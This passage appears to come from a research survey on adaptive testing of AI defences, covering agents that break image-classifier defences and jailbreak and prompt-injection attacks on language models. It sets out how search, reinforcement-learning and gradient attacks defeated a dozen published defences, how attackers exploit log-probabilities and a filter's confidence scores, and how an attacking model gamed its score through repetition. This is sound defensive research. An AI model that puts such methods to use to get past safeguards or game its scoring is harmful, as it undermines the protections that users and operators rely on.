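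The later failures are more relevant. Nine defences ran, but the agent could not make them differentiable, almost always because they contained an operation with no simple differentiable version. For another defence, the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the pixels, which gave the attack a gradient that did not point in a useful direction. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that did not lead to adversarial examples, the agent never found the right fix. The best attempt left "Ensemble everything everywhere" with 83.7% accuracy, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reduced it to 11.3% by hand. But agents did break k-Winners-Take-All, and one reduced its accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%.

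Results improved within months. The conference version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), includes a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and a combined score that counts a defence as broken if any agent in a group breaks it:

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best group of agents | 87% | 37% |

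The two Claude models performed almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Scores on tidy exercises are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent would evaluate a new defence.

A perfect score on the real defences may be impossible. They include TRADES, a form of adversarial training that has 84.9% accuracy without an attack and kept 53.1% under AutoAttack. To break it by the benchmark's standard, an attack would have to push accuracy below about 42%, roughly 11 points lower than AutoAttack did. On the other hand, the models may have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training. The researchers doubt that this helped much, because even giving a model the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate.

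These scores date from 2025 and are best read as a minimum, because coding agents have become much more capable since. In *Claudini*, a study from March 2026, researchers gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models, and a script that scored each new attempt under a fixed computing budget. The agents repeatedly changed the attacks and kept the changes that improved the score. *Claudini* reports that the best resulting attack on one safeguard model succeeded on up to 80% of a set of dangerous requests, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

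*Claudini* (2026) describes this as a step towards fully automated adaptive testing. The agents' methods beat all the existing ones, but the paper acknowledges that they included no "genuinely novel methods" and suggests that the set-up, rather than a limit of the agents, may be responsible. The agents had full access to the models' parameters and a clear score to improve, both of which an evaluator can supply for most image defences.

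The 2020 claim still holds for fixed sets of attacks such as AutoAttack, but it no longer holds in general, because agents can already study and break some defences without human help. An agent that reports failure may have been unable to run the code or may have followed a useless gradient, so a person or another agent still has to check why the attack failed.

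## Adaptive evaluation of language-model defences

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts against the user's wishes.

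Much of the method for testing image defences also applies to language models. The evaluator still needs a threat model and an attack designed for the defence, and a failed attack is still weak evidence that the defence is robust. Attackers may likewise have access to the model's parameters, its output probabilities, or only its final answer.

### What changes when the input is text

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, find and measure than attacks on image classifiers.

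Adversarial inputs are harder to find for language models than for image classifiers because text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only replace a token (a word or part of a word) with another token. A gradient attack has to compute a direction in the model's internal representation and then jump to a real token, where the gradient may be quite different. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the best-known gradient attack, GCG, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a passage of that length. Square Attack often needs fewer than a hundred queries to fool an undefended image classifier.

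Researchers also have not agreed on a perturbation budget for language models. Images have a budget because a small change leaves the correct label the same. A language model, however, should refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter how the user words the request, so researchers usually allow any prompt. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model. But not every prompt that leads to harmful output reveals a weakness. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker already has.

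Finally, evaluators have to decide whether an attack succeeded. They can check an image classifier's answer against the label, but whether a reply is harmful is a matter of opinion, so they usually use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with such judges. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. An attack can fool the judge as well as the target. And a defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge will score well whether or not it is effective. In the extreme case, a defence that blocked every reply the judge would label unsafe would have a measured attack success rate of zero.

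Prompt injections are easier to score because the evaluator can often check whether the agent took the forbidden action, such as sending a particular email.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Its researchers, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, the majority of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences are of four types:

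- Prompting defences add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks the untrusted material so that the model can recognise it and ignore any instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds a passage optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. These are Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
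- Filters use a separate classifier to flag suspicious text. These are Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the input, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes any of the same actions.

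In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores them, keeps the best and uses the results to propose more. The team considers gradient attacks on text unreliable, so they used one, GCG, only against RPO. Their reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks, using 32 sessions of five attempts per case. Their search attack asks a language model to improve on earlier candidates, with up to 800 queries per case. The human attacks came from a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

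The table shows results from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which agents use tools such as email and calendars. The attack success rates come from 80 cases. The static attack is one fixed template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
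| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

An evaluator who used only the static attack would have concluded that PIGuard and MELON stop every injection. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so it could not show whether any defence worked. Testing an attack on the undefended model also exposes weak transfer attacks on images.

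The paper reports that static attacks had a success rate "as low as 1%" against the two prompting defences in the table, but the search attack succeeded over 95% of the time. The 1% apparently comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Static attacks succeeded against that model only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the static success rate by just two percentage points, so the defence never appeared to add much robustness there for the search attack to disprove.

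The results for GPT-5 Mini are less conclusive. Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success from 75% to 47%. The choice of 80 cases can't explain a difference that large, but the search itself varies a lot from run to run. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break these defences too, but they did not test this. PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%, so some of its resistance may come from blocking too much.

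The other five defences did no better:

| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% success |
| RPO | Gradient | 96% success |
| Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% success |
| StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% success (originally reported as 2% under static attacks) |
| Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |

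The training defences failed much as image classifiers trained on FGSM did, because a new search found attacks that the training had not covered. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes separate work in which Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100% attack success rate against both released Circuit Breakers models, with only three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacking model was not told about the defence, and in 95% when it had full details. Keeping MELON's design secret would not have protected it, because most of the attack's success came from general search.

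Human attackers did better still. In 29 scenarios covered by both the competition and the search attack, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This compares one run of the search with the best of up to several hundred people. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack. Expert humans were therefore only slightly ahead in 2025, and automated search has improved since.

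The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, for example, the attacking model raised its score through repetition, which showed nothing about the defence.

### Graded feedback

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token. An attacker can use these probabilities, like an image classifier's scores, to see which failed attempts came closest to succeeding. Suppose two prompts lead to a refusal, but the model gives a helpful answer a probability of 0.1% after the first and 2% after the second. An attacker can see from the probabilities that the second prompt is more promising, but would learn almost nothing from the refusals alone.

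A safety filter's confidence is also useful to an attacker. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks inputs that it rates 0.98 and 0.60, but an attacker who sees those scores can tell that the second is much closer to getting through. When *The Attacker Moves Second* tested filters, its search attack received the filter's confidence as well as its decision. Several of these filters are published models, so an attacker can run a copy and read its confidence even if the deployed service hides it.

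Attackers can also produce their own ratings. In the search attack, a second language model read the agent's behaviour and rated each attempt from 1 to 10. The researchers explain that a success-or-failure signal alone would have turned the attack into random search, and that token probabilities were not useful for it either. Their reinforcement-learning attacks did use token probabilities. Hiding these probabilities should therefore hinder some attacks, but attackers can still get graded feedback as long as they see informative text.

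The outputs attackers can see depend on the provider and model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, listed log-probabilities for each token in an answer and its most likely alternatives as an optional output. A refusal could come back as a separate type of output containing only a text explanation.

Some models may not return log-probabilities. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes getting them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off, but getting an empty list when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off, so they may not return log-probabilities at all.

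Google seems to have restricted access to log-probabilities in its newer Gemini models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced the feature for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform. In a later post on Google's forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user quotes an error message that the feature is "not supported for this model". Another user, J_Kvt, reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that it still works with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are users' reports, and they don't establish whether Google removed the feature for security reasons.

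### Adapting over several rounds

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much attackers gain from seeing a model's replies. Their benchmark, presented at ICML 2026, has 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that must not reveal a previous user's password. A language model plays the attacker, with up to 15 rounds. It has access to all its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defending model starts afresh each round. Three models played both roles, with five contests per scenario for each pairing of attacker and defender, or 945 in total.

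| Defending model | Attack success after 1 round | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These are revised figures. The ICML abstract gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after adaptation. The success rates were still rising at round 15, so an attacker who continued for more rounds could achieve higher rates.

Fifteen rounds give the attacker 15 chances, so the table alone does not show that adaptation helped. If every attempt on Gemini had an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker would succeed in about 14% of contests, which is not far below 16.8%. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on three scenarios, in which some attackers could not see their earlier attempts or the replies. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests and attackers without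 it won none. This is strong evidence that feedback helps attackers in those scenarios, even when it consists mostly of text.

When the defending model could also see the earlier rounds, attack success fell from 31 of 54 contests to 17. An attacker with instructions adapted to a defender with memory won only 8, so those instructions were probably worse than the original ones. Giving the model a memory resembles the stateful detection of image attacks, and an attacker can avoid this defence by opening a new session.

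The researchers also replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model originally attacked, but only 12% against the other two. A fixed collection of old attacks is therefore a weak test of a new model, much as transferred adversarial examples are a weak test of an image classifier.

Even with clearly defined goals, the results depended on the scoring rule. The main rule mostly checks particular parts of the output and sometimes ignores secrets mentioned in a refusal. A broader rule searches the entire output for forbidden text. Switching to the broader rule raised the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152. Opus went from 25 losses to 48 and GPT-5.4 from 30 to 34, which reversed their order. Some of the additional cases were harmless repetitions of text the attacker had supplied.

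An overall success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model and scenario, Opus revealed the password in 30 and Gemini in 3. But when a forged message claimed the authority to accept a scientific paper, Gemini complied in 26 contests and Opus in none. A paragraph instructing the models to distrust later additions to a document eliminated successful attacks in the paper-reviewing scenario but had no effect in the password scenario.

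### The defenders' reply

Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers may spend another decade on these problems without meaningful progress. The ICML 2026 version of their paper has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Besides the difficulties with text, budgets and judges, they point out that companies change their models and filters without notice, so nobody can reliably repeat an earlier test. They accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but see little improvement against the strongest attacks.

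Defenders can reply that a deployed product does not have to survive unlimited attacks on a single component. It can combine a trained model with filters, monitoring and limits on what an agent may do, and its operator can suspend accounts that keep triggering alarms. *The Attacker Moves Second* evaluates whether a defence can be broken and, by design, does not consider how much work that takes.

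Results from the paper's competition partly support this reply. In one MELON scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. If attempts were independent, an attacker allowed ten would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once without MELON and a 4% chance with it. But results for other models and defences were mixed. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%), perhaps because the people who made the two sets of submissions differed in skill or experience.

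A limit on attempts works only if attackers can't practise elsewhere. Someone planning a prompt injection may be able to develop it on their own account, or on another product that uses the same model, and then use it on the victim once. The 67% success rate for replayed attacks suggests that this would often work. Limits are more useful against jailbreaks of a closed system with unusual safeguards, because the attacker has nowhere else to practise.

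Adding layers of defence also helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but an adaptive attacker searches for inputs that both filters miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that its attacks still worked against several safeguards combined.

Defence layers that don't depend on a model's judgement are more promising. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each reply before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits secrets that the defender can specify exactly, but it is much harder to write for harmful advice, which can take many forms.

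Another approach is to have the agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted material, so that hidden instructions can't add new actions. *The Attacker Moves Second* left these defences out because its attacks would inevitably have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They are therefore an important exception to its results, although they work only for tasks the agent can plan in advance.

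Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have protected users, but object that the systems' complexity and secrecy prevent outsiders from testing them properly. The case for these systems would be stronger if companies let independent testers attack the whole system with full knowledge of its design, under the same limits on attempts and accounts that real attackers face.
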